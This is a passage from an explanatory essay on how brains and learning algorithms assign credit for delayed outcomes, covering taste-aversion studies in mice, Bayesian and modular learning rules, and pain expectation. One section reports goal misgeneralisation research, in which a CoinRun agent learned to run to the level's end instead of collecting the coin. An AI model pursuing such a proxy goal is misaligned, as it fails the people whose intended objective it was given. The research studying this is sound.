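Zimmerman, Bolkan and colleagues (2025), in *A neural mechanism for learning from delayed postingestive feedback*, looked for where a mouse's brain links a flavour to the illness that follows it. Thirsty mice drank grape Kool-Aid sweetened with saccharin. The drink was new to half of them, and the others had drunk it on each of the previous four days. Half an hour later, the mice received an injection of either lithium chloride, which made them ill, or harmless salt water. Two days later, the mice that had become ill after the new flavour strongly avoided it. Those that already knew the flavour still preferred it to water.

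Zimmerman and colleagues also examined the brains of 72 other mice for FOS, a protein that neurons make after being active, either after the drink, during the illness or after the mice tasted the flavour again days later. A network of amygdala regions was more active in the new-flavour group at all three stages. The difference was especially clear in the *central amygdala*, which receives signals from the CGRP neurons in the brainstem.

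Zimmerman and colleagues next stimulated the CGRP neurons directly instead of making the mice ill. Half an hour after the drink, they used light to switch these neurons on and off for 45 minutes. Mice learned to avoid a new flavour but not a familiar one, as they had with lithium chloride. Activating only the fibres that reach the central amygdala also produced an aversion. Inhibiting those fibres during real illness weakened the aversion without abolishing it, so other connections must contribute too.

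The brain could link the flavour to the later illness in three ways. The neurons that responded to the flavour might keep firing until the illness began, the illness might make them fire again, or it might activate different neurons that join the memory later. To find out which, Zimmerman and colleagues recorded the same neurons throughout the experiment. Eight mice drank the new flavour from one port and water from another, then moved to a different box so that the surroundings wouldn't remind them of the drink.

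The new flavour activated 34 per cent of the neurons recorded in the central amygdala, compared with 11 per cent for water. Almost all the neurons became less active once the mice stopped drinking, which is evidence against continuous firing. When light activated the CGRP neurons half an hour later, the neurons that preferred the flavour fired again. Neurons that preferred water, or had no preference, responded much less.

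Zimmerman and colleagues also trained a statistical model to tell from this activity whether a mouse was drinking the flavour, drinking water or doing neither. In tests on the drinking period, the model was wrong in 4 of 720 cases. They then applied it to the period of CGRP stimulation, when the mice had nothing to drink. The model repeatedly classified the activity as drinking the flavour, but rarely as drinking water.

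Lithium chloride had the same effect in four other mice. The experimenters had destroyed the CGRP neurons in another four, and in these mice illness did not activate the flavour neurons more than other neurons. Mice without CGRP neurons also learned a weaker aversion.

The day after the CGRP stimulation, the mice tasted the flavour again. The 10% of flavour neurons that had responded most strongly to the stimulation now responded more to the flavour than before, while the rest changed little. In mice that drank a new flavour without becoming ill, the flavour neurons responded less by the third day. The brain seems to strengthen its response to a flavour when illness follows and let the response fade when it doesn't.

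The same stimulation of CGRP neurons activated more neurons in the central amygdala after a mouse drank a new flavour than after it drank a familiar one. The response therefore depended on what the mouse had just drunk, which strong connections from CGRP neurons to all flavour-responsive amygdala neurons would not explain on their own.

It is less certain that the reactivation causes the learning. The neurons that fired most during the stimulation changed most afterwards, but this is a correlation. Destroying the CGRP neurons prevents the reactivation but also removes much of the illness signal, so it can't isolate the effect of the reactivation. A stronger test would leave the illness signal intact and silence only the flavour neurons while the mouse is ill.

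*Ingestion-activated CGRP neurons control learning but not satiety* reports that some CGRP neurons respond to illness, while a separate group responds when a mouse drinks something pleasant. Silencing CGRP neurons only while the mouse drank prevented the aversion. The neurons that respond to the drink may help to mark the flavour for later learning, but the experiment doesn't show how they contribute.

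### What marks the flavour in the meantime

The mechanism that Zimmerman and colleagues found explains part of how the brain links eating to illness that comes later. Carter (2025) wrote in a commentary that it can explain this link, but something still has to determine which amygdala neurons respond when the CGRP neurons become active. Those amygdala neurons had mostly stopped responding to the flavour half an hour earlier, so the brain still needs some kind of long-lasting trace.

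Zimmerman and colleagues suggest that the trace is chemical. They measured PKA activity in the central amygdala of 13 mice. A new flavour increased it for tens of seconds, while a familiar one had little effect. PKA activates a protein called CREB, which can make a neuron easier to excite for much longer, so neurons that had recently responded to a new flavour would respond more readily to the illness signal. But the measurements cover only PKA, the first step, and its activity increased for far less than half an hour. Gerstner and colleagues describe chemical tags at synapses that last about an hour, which would be long enough for these mice but not for the traveller.

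Unlike the slow trace that led the brain to treat the bed as the cause, a trace of this kind would register new flavours strongly, and familiar flavours and events without a flavour weakly or not at all. It could therefore last for hours without accumulating hundreds of possible causes.

Reactivation would also simplify the learning. In the rule that trained the traveller's sweetness predictor, a feature's weight changes by α(s − p)x, where x is the feature's activity when the signal arrives. At five o'clock the fruit would normally have an x of zero, so the pain couldn't change its weight. If the illness signal raises x to 0.6, α is 0.25 and the pain is unexpected (s = 1, p = 0), the fruit's weight rises by 0.15. The stall's weight stays the same unless the signal reactivates the stall too. With reactivation, one of Byrnes's trained predictors could learn from a meal five hours earlier,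 even though its rule changes only the weights of currently active features.

As in ANCCR, the search runs backward from the outcome. But ANCCR compares how often a cue comes before the outcome with how often the cue occurs overall, and a mouse that falls ill once has little data for that comparison. It has to rely mostly on its assumptions about taste and novelty.

Zimmerman and colleagues leave open how precisely the illness signal can pick out a flavour. Their mice had one new flavour and plain water, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen with two new ones.

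### Food that helps later

Animals also have to learn which foods nourish them. In a standard experiment, which the psychologist Anthony Sclafani used extensively, rats drink two calorie-free drinks with different flavours. When they drink one, a tube delivers nutrients straight into the stomach, and when they drink the other, it delivers water. The rats come to prefer the flavour that came with nutrients, although they never tasted the nutrients.

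The vagus nerve, which connects the gut with the brainstem, could carry part of this signal. In *A Neural Circuit for Gut-Induced Reward*, Han, Tellez and colleagues (2018) used light to activate the vagal neurons that sense the state of the gut. Mice repeatedly poked their noses into a hole to activate the neurons on the right side of the body. They also came to prefer flavours and places paired with this stimulation. Activating the neurons on the left side had none of these effects.

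The right-hand neurons triggered dopamine release from the substantia nigra, a part of the midbrain. *Neuroimaging and modulation in obesity and diabetes research*, a meeting report, describes a route from fat-detecting cells in the upper intestine through the vagus nerve, the medulla, the parabrachial nucleus and the substantia nigra to the upper part of the striatum. The experiment used light, which bypasses the gut's own sensors, so it couldn't show which events in the gut normally activate the route. Scientific American mentioned specific foods and stomach stretching as possible triggers that future studies could tell apart.

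The vagus nerve may also affect how much an animal wants food in general. *Gut-to-brain interoceptive pathways in emotion-related behaviors* reports that animals whose vagus nerve had been cut below the diaphragm could still learn to work for a reward but completed fewer trials. *The gut-brain vagal axis governs mesolimbic dopamine dynamics and reward events* found that an intact vagus nerve matters for the rewarding effects of addictive drugs as well as food. The nerve therefore probably does more than help the brain work out which food was nourishing.

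A burst of dopamine doesn't solve the problem of delay by itself. Suppose nutrients from the fruit cause a burst 20 minutes after the traveller's last bite, while she is looking at hats. Given the window Yagishita and colleagues measured, the burst would strengthen synapses active in the previous two seconds, and she would learn to like the hats rather than the fruit. If she is still eating when the first nutrients reach her gut, the flavour and the signal overlap, so the delay is less of a problem. Otherwise, something has to mark or reactivate the flavour, as in the illness experiments.

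Thirst provides a clearer case of delay, because water takes time to pass from the gut into the blood. Grove and colleagues (2022), in *Dopamine subsystems that track internal states*, found dopamine neurons in the mouse midbrain that track the body's hydration tens of minutes after a drink. Other dopamine neurons responded to nutrients in the gut. The researchers then separated a fluid's effects in the mouth from how well it later rehydrated the mouse. The mice quickly learned to prefer the more rehydrating fluid, but not if the researchers silenced the dopamine neurons after the mice drank.

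This could provide the later signal of actual hydration that Keramati and Gutkin's model lacked, which would correct the animal's estimate of how a drink will affect its body. The result also limits what can be concluded from the older experiment in which animals did not work regularly for water delivered straight into the stomach. Water that bypasses the mouth may be a poor reward for pecking a key, but its delayed effects can still teach an animal which drink to choose.

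The amygdala seems to help animals learn from delayed benefits as well as delayed harm. In mice, activating dopamine fibres in the front part of the *basolateral amygdala*, next to the central amygdala, makes them learn to prefer a flavour as if nutrients had followed it. Some neurons in this area respond both to tastes and to later signals from the gut, and silencing them prevents the learning. Zimmerman and colleagues suggest that nutrients might reactivate the brain's representation of a recent flavour much as illness does, but they tested only illness in their recordings.

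### What the traveller's brain would blame

If the traveller learns as these rats and mice do, her brain will attribute her stomach pain to the fruit, because its flavour was new to her. She has drunk water all her life, and the stall and her companion were not part of what she tasted. If the spice was also new to her, her brain may attribute some of the pain to it, because she tasted it in the same bite as the fruit.

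Blaming the new fruit is a sensible guess. Suppose one new food in 20 makes her ill, while the fish she has often eaten at her lodgings makes her ill one time in 100. If she eats both and falls ill, the fruit is five times as likely as the fish to be the cause, so the guess will be right about five times in six. When it is wrong, she loses only one harmless fruit, whereas failing to blame a poison could kill her.

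The guess will be wrong if the heat spoiled the fish that day. She has eaten the fish safely many times, so she will blame the fruit instead. She would overlook contaminated tap water for the same reason. If the spice hurt her only because her stomach was empty, she may learn to avoid it even after a large meal, when it would be harmless. And if she caught a stomach bug from her companion, no food was responsible, but she may still blame the fruit because it was the newest thing she had tasted.

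People do make this last kind of mistake. Ilene Bernstein reported in 1978 that children who ate an unusual flavour of ice cream before chemotherapy that upset their stomachs were later more likely to refuse that flavour, even though the drugs had made them ill.

Knowing what caused the sickness may not prevent an aversion to another food. Dickinson could easily have suspected the wine after his night of sickness in Sicily, but it was watermelon that made him gag afterwards. If a nausea predictor learns from recent flavours by its own rule, the traveller could be certain that the fish was to blame and still feel sick at the thought of the fruit.

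## Dividing credit among a very large number of models

When the traveller has a stomach ache, the brain can look for the cause mainly among new tastes. Without that shortcut, it would have to consider every feature it had represented that day, perhaps using thousands of internal models that each predict the pain from a different feature. Messy evidence is a bigger problem than the number of candidates, though.

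### A thousand candidates and ten meals

Imagine that 1,000 features could cause a pain and that exactly one of them does. Each feature is present in half of all meals, independently of the others. Pain follows whenever the cause is present and never otherwise. An ideal learner can then rule out any feature that was missing from a painful meal or present in a painless one. Each meal rules out about half of the remaining wrong features, so the average number left after n meals is:

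999 / 2ⁿ

After ten meals, about one wrong feature is left. After 15, there is only a 3 per cent chance that any are left. A million features would take only about ten more meals than a thousand, because doubling the number of features adds one meal.

Real meals are less helpful. Sometimes the cause is present and no pain follows, or pain comes from something else. If a fraction ε of meals mislead in this way, the learner can't rule out a feature after a single mismatch. Information theory gives the approximate minimum number of meals for N candidates:

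n ≈ log₂N / (1 − H(ε)), where H(ε) = −ε log₂ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

The same kind of calculation works for other complications.

| What the meals are like | Approximate minimum number of meals |
|---|---|
| As described above | 10 |
| One meal in five misleads | 36 |
| Two meals in five mislead | 343 |
| Each feature is in only one meal in 20 | 35 |
| The cause is a pair of features together | 23 |
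| The cause may be any combination of features | 1,000 |
| The cause always occurs with another feature | No number is enough |

No brain could also store a model for every combination of features, because a thousand features have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ subsets, a number with 302 digits.

### Weighing models by their predictions

When some meals mislead, an ideal learner gives each model a probability and revises it with Bayes' rule:

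wₖ ← wₖ P(s | k) / Σⱼ wⱼ P(s | j)

Here wₖ is the probability of model k, and P(s | k) is the chance that model k gave to the signal that arrived. Suppose the traveller has three models, one attributing her pain to the fruit, one to the spice and one to the tap water. Each gives pain an 80 per cent chance after a meal that includes its cause and a 20 per cent chance after any other meal.

| Meal | Fruit model | Spice model | Water model |
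|---|---|---|---|
| Before any meal | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Fruit and water, then pain | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.44 |
| Water only, no pain | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

This rule could fill a gap in Byrnes's proposal, which lets models gain prominence by predicting well but doesn't specify how much they gain. Applying the rule to 1,000 models takes little computation, especially if they run in parallel. But each model's new probability depends on how well all the others predicted, so something has to collect results from across the whole brain.

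The rule also fails if the true cause isn't among the models. The probabilities always add up to one, so when every model predicts badly, the least bad one still gains probability. If the traveller's brain has no model for spoiled fish, it may become almost certain that the fruit was the cause.

People seem to save effort by ignoring unlikely explanations. McNamee (2014) compared several models of how people inferred a hidden state in a decision task. The results suggested that people dropped improbable hypotheses and stopped updating them. This leaves fewer hypotheses to track, but a few misleading meals could eliminate the true cause, and later evidence wouldn't help unless the brain considered that cause again.

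Latent-cause models, such as those that Samuel Gershman and Yael Niv developed for conditioning, don't need a fixed list. They group experiences by the inferred situation and can always add a new group. Before the outcome is known, the probabilities for the next meal are:

P(existing group k) = nₖ / (n + a)

P(new group) = a / (n + a)

Here nₖ is the number of earlier meals in group k, n is the total number of earlier meals, and a determines how readily the learner adds groups. Suppose the traveller has had ten painless fruit lunches, all in one group, and a is 1. The next lunch has a 1 in 11 chance of belonging to a new group. If the chance of pain is 5 per cent in the old group and 50 per cent in a new one, a painful lunch is equally likely to belong to either (10/11 × 0.05 = 1/11 × 0.5).

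Her brain could therefore treat the painful lunch as an exception and leave much of the fruit's good record intact, even if it hadn't noticed the heat or the spoiled fish. It would know that something was different that day but not what it was.

Ten meals can be grouped in 115,975 ways, so practical versions of these models track only a few groupings. If a is too high, she treats every painful meal as an exception and never learns that a food is poisonous. If a is too low, she concludes from one spoiled batch that the fruit itself is bad.

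### Modules that specialise

Bayes' rule changes only the weights of the models, but the models also have to learn. In 1991 Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan and colleagues proposed a *mixture of experts*, a group of small networks with another network that sets how much each one counts. Earlier systems compared the right answer with the experts' combined output, so each expert learned to make up for the others' mistakes. Jacobs and colleagues compared the answer with each expert's own output and gave more training to the experts that did relatively well.

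Kenji Doya and colleagues applied a similar idea to reinforcement learning in 2002. Each of their modules predicts what will happen next and receives a share of *responsibility* that depends on its error eᵢ:

λᵢ = exp(−eᵢ² / 2σ²) / Σⱼ exp(−eⱼ² / 2σ²)

Each module then learns in proportion to its responsibility, and σ determines how sharply the formula favours the best module. Doya and colleagues tested this on a simulated hunting game and a pendulum, both with conditions that changed over time.

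This could help the traveller if the spice hurts her only on an empty stomach. Suppose one module predicts a pain of 0.9 after spicy food and another predicts 0.1. She eats some before breakfast and has a pain of 1. With σ at 0.3, the modules' responsibilities are about 0.99 and 0.01. At a learning rate of 0.25, the second module's prediction rises by only 0.003, instead of the 0.225 it would have risen with full responsibility. It therefore keeps what it learned from spicy food eaten after large meals.

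The modules have to start out different, because identical ones would always get the same training. But a module with a small early advantage learns more, which makes it better still, and it may end up doing everything.

### One reward for every unit

A simpler method doesn't compare models at all. The brain varies the activity of each unit slightly at random and sends the same reward signal to all of them. Each unit then strengthens whichever variations came before a better result than usual:

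Δwᵢ = αRξᵢ

Here ξᵢ is the unit's random variation, either +1 or −1, and R is how much better the result was than usual. Friedberg's program did something similar when, after a success, it strengthened whatever instructions had been in place.

The drawback is that every unit's variation affects the reward that all the others receive. If N units contribute equally, R is the sum of all their variations, and the credit that unit i receives is:

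Rξᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ≠ᵢ ξⱼξᵢ

The 1 is the unit's own contribution. The rest is noise from the other N − 1 units, which averages to zero but has a typical size of √(N − 1). Averaging over many trials reduces the noise only by a factor of the square root of the number of trials.

| Units that affect the result | Typical noise in one trial | Trials before noise falls to the size of the unit's own contribution |
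|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 999 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 999,999 |

Units that have no effect on the result don't add to this noise. If only one unit in 1,000 mattered, its credit would be exactly 1 every time, while each of the other units would get +1 or −1 at random. After ten trials, about one of the others would have a perfect record by chance, as in the example with the meals. But a good afternoon depends on many things the traveller's brain did.

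Unlike the other methods, random variation can't be influenced by hidden causes such as the heat, so any lasting link it reveals is causal. But it works only for things the brain can vary, which excludes the weather.

### A separate error for each connection

*Backpropagation*, which trains nearly all modern neural networks, calculates how much each connection contributed to an error. The network first makes a prediction. The error then passes backwards through the network, and unit j receives:

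δⱼ = f′(aⱼ) Σₖ wⱼₖδₖ

Here δₖ is the error of a unit that j sends signals to, wⱼₖ is the strength of that connection, and f′(aⱼ) is how sensitive j's output is to its input. A connection from unit i to unit j changes by αδⱼxᵢ, where xᵢ is the activity of unit i. Suppose a pain prediction is too low by 0.6, and two units with a sensitivity of 1 feed it through connections of strength 0.5 and 0.1. Their errors are 0.30 and 0.06. One backward pass calculates an error for every connection, without the noise of a broadcast reward.

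It is hard to see how neurons could do this, because the backward pass has to use the strengths of the forward connections, and ordinary synapses mainly carry signals one way. Salvatori, Mali and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Brain-Inspired Deep Learning via Predictive Coding*, review an alternative that uses only information from neighbouring units. In *predictive coding*, higher levels of the network predict the activity of lower ones, and each unit has an error e, the difference between its activity and the prediction. Learning takes three steps:

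1. Set the lowest units to what the senses report.
2. Let the other units change until the total squared error, ½Σe², is as small as possible.
3. Change each connection using the error next to it.

In one example chain, spice predicts stomach irritation and irritation predicts pain. The spice is present, with a value of 1, and predicts an irritation of 0.5, which predicts a pain of 0.5. The actual pain is 1, so at first the whole error of 0.5 is in the pain prediction. The irritation then settles at 0.75, halfway between the 0.5 predicted from the spice and the 1 that would explain the pain. This leaves an error of 0.25 at each step, so both connections become stronger.

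In *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience*, Millidge (2021) found that predictive coding can closely approximate backpropagation under certain conditions. He also tested whether it needs three features that seem unrealistic in a brain, such as backward connections that exactly match the forward ones. Image-recognition networks learned about as well or only slightly worse after he removed any one of the three. Removing all three lowered accuracy in every test, and some networks then did little better than chance.

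Directed errors divide credit precisely within the existing network, but they can't assign credit to a feature that has no path to the prediction.

### Attention shortens the list

The brain could make any of these methods easier by learning about fewer features at a time. In *Reinforcement Learning in Multidimensional Environments Relies on Attention Mechanisms* (Niv, Daniel and colleagues, 2015), 22 people chose between objects that differed in colour, shape and texture, but only one of these features affected the reward. Brain scans suggested that a network in the parietal and frontal cortex selects what to learn about, while the basal ganglia, which include the striatum, learn from the reward.

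Leong, Radulescu and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Interaction between Reinforcement Learning and Attention in Multidimensional Environments*, measured attention more directly. Twenty-five people chose between three combined pictures, each of which showed a face, a landmark and a tool. In each game of 25 trials, one feature, such as a wrench, brought a reward 75 per cent of the time, and choices without it did so 25 per cent of the time. Leong and colleagues estimated attention from eye movements and from patterns of brain activity. They then compared models of how people learned. The best one was:

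V = Σφᵢvᵢ

vᵢ ← vᵢ + αφᵢ(r − V)

Here vᵢ is the value of a feature in the chosen picture, φᵢ is the share of attention on its category, and r is the reward. If α is 0.3, the error is 0.6 and attention is divided 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 among three categories, the values of the three features rise by 0.144, 0.018 and 0.018. With equal attention, each would rise by 0.06.

The model in which attention affected both choice and learning predicted choices best for 21 of the 25 people. Its values and errors also matched activity in the prefrontal cortex and striatum better than those of models in which attention affected only one of these or neither. Attention also depended on what people had learned. They attended to the category with the most valuable feature 72 per cent of the time when their attention was strongly focused, compared with 49 per cent when it was weakly focused.

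This can make mistakes persist. If someone attends to tools because a wrench was rewarded twice by chance, she learns little about the face that mattered. By a strict measure, people learned the right feature in an average of only 11.3 of the 25 games. But with nine candidates and a quarter of outcomes misleading, the formula for noisy meals gives a minimum of about 17 trials, so even an ideal learner would have had little time to spare.

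Leong and colleagues measured attention but didn't control it, so their results can't prove that focusing made people learn faster. They also used only three categories, far fewer than a thousand features. With that many features, something has to direct attention to a few promising ones before the brain has any evidence about the rest. Inherited preferences, such as the preference for new tastes after illness, could do that.

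### Monkeys that credited the wrong choice

Walton, Behrens and colleagues (2010), in *Separable Learning Systems in the Macaque Brain*, studied what happens when the brain can't link a reward to the choice that earned it. Six macaques chose repeatedly among three pictures whose chances of reward changed over time. About halfway through a session, a different picture became the most likely to earn a reward. The three monkeys with damage to the *orbitofrontal cortex*, on the underside of the frontal lobe, had trouble finding that picture.

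After surgery, these monkeys switched between pictures 1.6 to 4.7 times as often as they had before it, depending on the version of the task. Before the change, they also responded normally when the reward from their favourite picture became more or less frequent. These results count against an old explanation that such animals can't stop making a choice that used to be rewarded.

Walton and colleagues therefore looked at which earlier choices each reward had affected. In healthy monkeys, a reward mainly strengthened the choice that had produced it, though it also had a small effect on other choices made around the same time. In the monkeys with damage, a reward had a much weaker effect on the choice that had produced it, but it still affected the choices made around the same time.

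Suppose a monkey chooses picture A three times and then picture B, which brings a reward. If credit depends only on how recent each choice was, B might get 0.4 and the three choices of A might get 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, which gives A more credit in total (0.6) than B. The monkeys with damage behaved this way. After a long run of A, a reward for B made them more likely to return to A. The reward also made them less likely to pick the third picture, so they weren't choosing at random.

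This kind of learning works well enough as long as an animal keeps making the same choice. It would work badly for the traveller on the day she first tried the fruit after a week of melon.

*Medial and orbital frontal cortex in decision making and flexible behavior* places the critical area further to the side than earlier research did, in area 47/12o, at the outer edge of the orbitofrontal cortex. *Ultrasound modulation of macaque prefrontal cortex selectively alters credit assignment–related activity* supports this. Temporarily disrupting area 47/12o with ultrasound affected how monkeys assigned credit, but left intact a signal in the nearby insula that tracks how good recent rewards have been overall. An animal that relies on this signal will repeat whatever it did when rewards were good.

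People may use the overall signal differently from macaques. *Local and global reward learning in the lateral frontal cortex* reports that macaques tended to stay with a choice when recent rewards had been good, while human participants tended to switch. The tasks weren't identical, so this may not be a difference between the species.

*Neural mechanisms of credit assignment for delayed outcomes during contingent learning* (Witkowski, Rondot and colleagues, 2025) examined how the human brain links an outcome to an earlier choice. Twenty people chose between two shapes that led to different gift cards. When they saw the outcome after a delay, activity in the outer orbitofrontal cortex and the hippocampus showed which shape they had chosen. The brain seemed to reactivate its representation of the choice when it needed to assign credit, much as illness reactivated the representation of the flavour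 in Zimmerman and colleagues' mice.

In a harder version, people made another choice before seeing the outcome of the previous one. Activity in the *frontopolar cortex*, near the front of the brain, then carried information about the earlier choice, whose outcome was still pending. When this information was clearer, the later activity in the orbitofrontal cortex and hippocampus was clearer too. But Witkowski and colleagues couldn't detect the earlier choice when the outcome arrived without taking the frontopolar activity into account. They had also told people which choice each outcome belonged to, so the experiment shows more about how the brain applies a known rule for assigning credit than about how it discovers one.

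### Dopamine errors about particular features

The standard theory of dopamine relies on a broadcast signal. Recordings from mice in a virtual maze made this harder to maintain, as The Transmitter's *Reconstructing dopamine’s link to reward* recounts. Some dopamine neurons responded to visual cues, others to movement or to other parts of the task. Nathaniel Daw, Ilana Witten and colleagues responded in 2024 with a model in which each neuron receives information about only some features and calculates its own part of the error. In simplified form:

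δᵢ = r/N + wᵢ(γxᵢ′ − xᵢ)

N is the number of groups of neurons, wᵢ is the weight of the feature that group i handles, and xᵢ and xᵢ′ are that feature's activity now and a moment later. If a reward of 1 arrives when the fruit predicts 0.6 and the stall predicts 0.2, and neither feature is active afterwards, each of the two groups gets half the reward. The fruit group's error is 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, and the stall group's is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. The two errors add up to 0.2, the ordinary prediction error.

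If dopamine from the two groups mixes when it reaches the striatum, every synapse gets the same total and learning is unchanged. The model then explains why the neurons vary but doesn't improve credit assignment. If the errors stay completely separate, each feature's prediction of its own share of the reward is learned regardless of what the others predict, so blocking disappears. The brain would need enough separation to direct the credit and enough mixing to make features compete.

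Joshua Dudman, who has proposed a different theory of dopamine, told The Transmitter that the model fits the data only qualitatively. *Pre-existing visual responses in a projection-defined dopamine population explain individual learning trajectories* reports signals in mice that agree with the model, but notes that these signals could instead come from the superior colliculus.

A 2025 paper, *Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories*, provides more specific evidence. In the outer part of the upper striatum of mice, dopamine carried an error based on only the relevant cues that each mouse was using to make its choices. This resembles learning weighted by attention and could trap a mouse in the same way, because an error that leaves out a cue does little to correct the mouse's neglect of it.

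Dopamine may not be the only source of specific errors. *Feature-specific prediction errors and surprise across macaque fronto-striatal circuits* describes neurons in four areas of the frontal cortex and striatum that signalled prediction errors about particular features of an object. These signals appeared shortly after more general error signals. Perhaps the brain first detects that something unexpected has happened and then works out which feature was responsible.

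Dopamine signals also seem to differ between brain areas. *Region-specific weighting of sensory intensity and reward prediction error by dopamine signals*, published in August 2026, compared dopamine release in four areas. In all four, release reflected both how intense an event was and how unexpected the reward was, but unexpectedness had more influence in the striatum than in the amygdala or prefrontal cortex.

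Local circuits could narrow the signal further. In September, *Cholinergic-dependent dopamine signals in mouse dorsomedial striatum* reported that frontal areas of the cortex can trigger dopamine release in this part of the mouse striatum through nearby cells that release acetylcholine, while visual and auditory areas can't. This might let the frontal cortex influence which synapses change during learning, though the experiments didn't test that.

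*Cholinergic modulation enables scalable action selection learning* (2025) uses a computer model to show how acetylcholine could help. In the model, acetylcholine controls learning separately in different channels of a simulated striatum. The model had to find the one stimulus that mattered while up to eight others appeared with it. It consistently succeeded, but it took longer with more distractors, and eight is far fewer than 999.

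### What more of the same evidence can't settle

If the vendor always sprinkles the same spice on the fruit, Bayes' rule multiplies the probabilities of the fruit and spice models by the same amount after every meal, so the model that was more likely at the start stays more likely by the same ratio. A shared error gives more credit to the more noticeable of the two, and backpropagation favours the one with stronger connections. After a hundred meals, the traveller's brain might settle firmly on an answer that depends only on its starting state.

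Accurate predictions don't guarantee that the brain has found the right cause. Millidge gave a predictive-coding program scrambled observations and had it estimate the hidden position, speed and acceleration behind them. It estimated them well when it was given the relationship between these quantities and the observations. When it had to learn that relationship from a random start, its prediction error fell quickly, but its estimates moved far from the true values.

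Artificial agents can make the same mistake about reward, which researchers call *goal misgeneralisation*. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the best-known example, in which an agent played CoinRun, a video game where it avoids obstacles and monsters to reach a coin. Only the coin gave a reward, but during training it was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often missed it and ran skilfully to the end. Getting the coin and getting to the end had both predicted every reward in training, and the agent had learned to get to the end.

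Researchers have found remedies for this game. The same paper reports that the mistake became less common as more of the training levels had the coin in a random place. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that small variations in the coin's position were enough, since an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level also collected coins placed elsewhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent learned the intended goal after it trained on the original levels and then continued to learn on levels where the coin had moved, without receiving any reward information from the later levels.

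Both remedies let the agent encounter the coin and the end of the level separately, which gave it evidence that the original levels lacked. The researchers could do this because they knew which two features to separate. The traveller has nobody to arrange her meals this way, and she may not suspect the spice.

She can arrange some informative meals herself. If each feature is in only one meal in 20, she would need at least 35 meals to find the cause by waiting for informative ones. She could find it in about ten by choosing meals that each contain half of the remaining candidates, but about half of those ten meals would hurt.

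Whether a test is worth the pain depends on how often she can use the answer. Suppose the fruit and the spice are equally likely to be the cause, and a stomach ache is as bad as ten fruits are good. The expected harm from eating one plain fruit then equals the pleasure of five fruits. There is also a 50 per cent chance that the fruit is harmless, in which case she can enjoy every plain fruit she eats from then on. The test is worthwhile if she would eat more than ten of them.

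Rats seem to choose informative meals too. In 1969 Paul Rozin reported that vitamin-deficient rats offered several foods tended to eat one at a time and leave a gap before the next. Each food's effects then had time to appear before the rat ate another.

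## When expectation changes the signal itself

The traveller could test the plain fruit by eating some and seeing whether her stomach hurts. But she already expects it to hurt, and people who expect more pain from a stimulus usually report more. The learning rules described so far compare a prediction with the signal that arrives, and most of them assume the prediction doesn't affect the signal. If it does, her test may give the wrong answer.

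### Estimating the state of the body

Signals from inside the body are often vague. A cramp could come from gas, spoiled fish or nerves before a journey. According to theories of *interoceptive inference*, the brain estimates the state of the body by combining these signals with what it expects. The neuroscientist Anil Seth proposed one version in 2013. In 2015, Lisa Feldman Barrett and Kyle Simmons proposed another, in which areas of the cortex that regulate the body send predictions to the insula, a fold of cortex that compares them with signals from the internal organs. *Pain suffering and the self. An active allostatic inference explanation* applies the idea to pain, treating it as the brain's inference that the self has been damaged.

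The usual formula weights each source by its reliability:

estimate = (πₑμ + πₛs) / (πₑ + πₛ)

Here μ is the expected level and s is the incoming signal. The reliability of each, πₑ for the expectation and πₛ for the signal, is 1 divided by its variance. Suppose someone expects a pain of 2 and the signal is 8. If the two are equally reliable, the estimate is 5. If the expectation is three times as reliable as the signal, the estimate is (3 × 2 + 8)/4, or 3.5.

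This is a good way to combine two noisy sources. If they are equally reliable and their errors are independent, the combined estimate has half the variance of either one. The theory doesn't depend on active inference's further claim that preferences are expectations. But it complicates Keramati and Gutkin's formula, which calculates reward from the body's actual state, because the brain may have only an estimate of that state.

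### Cues and pain ratings

Expecting relief can reduce pain (the *placebo effect*), and expecting harm can increase it (the *nocebo effect*). The relief from real painkillers also depends partly on expectation. *Consciousness in active inference* cites studies in which patients who knew they were being treated got considerably more relief than patients given a painkiller without knowing it.

In *Boundary effects of expectation in human pain perception* (2019), Hird, Charalambous and colleagues tested cases much like the example above. A cue indicated how much pain to expect, and the stimulus that followed sometimes differed from it by up to six points. People's pain ratings moved towards the cue, but the stimulus influenced them more.

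If the brain always gave expectation a quarter of the weight, a cue predicting level 2 would lower the rating of a level 4 stimulus by 0.5 and of a level 8 stimulus by 1.5. Hird and colleagues instead found that the cue's influence grew with the gap between cue and stimulus only up to a point, then weakened. They compare this to a wasp sting at a picnic, which hurts at once although nobody expected it. The effect was subtle in their first dataset and clearer in a second, whose analysis they had preregistered.

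The formula can fit this result if the brain treats a cue as unreliable when it differs too much from the signal. This seems sensible, but the weights then depend on the signal they are supposed to help interpret.

### A forecast that trains itself

Jepma, Koban and colleagues (2018) studied the effects of repeating such cues in *Behavioural and neural evidence for self-reinforcing expectancy effects on pain*. In two experiments, with 28 and 34 people, participants learned to associate shapes with drawings of thermometers that showed high or low temperatures. The shapes then appeared before real heat on the skin. According to *Hacking the Predictive Mind*, the heat was equally intense after both kinds of shape. People reported more pain after the "hot" shapes, and their brain responses to pain also moved towards what they expected. The pain they reported then influenced how much pain they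 expected the next time.

Yazdanpanah, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Social information creates self-fulfilling prophecies in judgments of pain*, describe this loop with two equations. In slightly simplified form:

O = ωE + (1 − ω)S

E ← E + α(O − E)

S is the strength of the stimulus, E is the expected pain, O is the pain the person perceives, ω is the weight on expectation, and α is the learning rate. The second equation is the usual error rule, except that the error is calculated from O, which already includes the expectation.

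Suppose the traveller expects a pain of 8 from the plain fruit, but the signal from her stomach is only 2 each time she eats it. With α at 0.25, her expectation changes as follows.

| Weight on expectation (ω) | Perceived pain after the first meal | Expected pain after ten meals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 0.21 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 3.6 |
| 0.75 | 6.5 | 5.1 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 8.0 |

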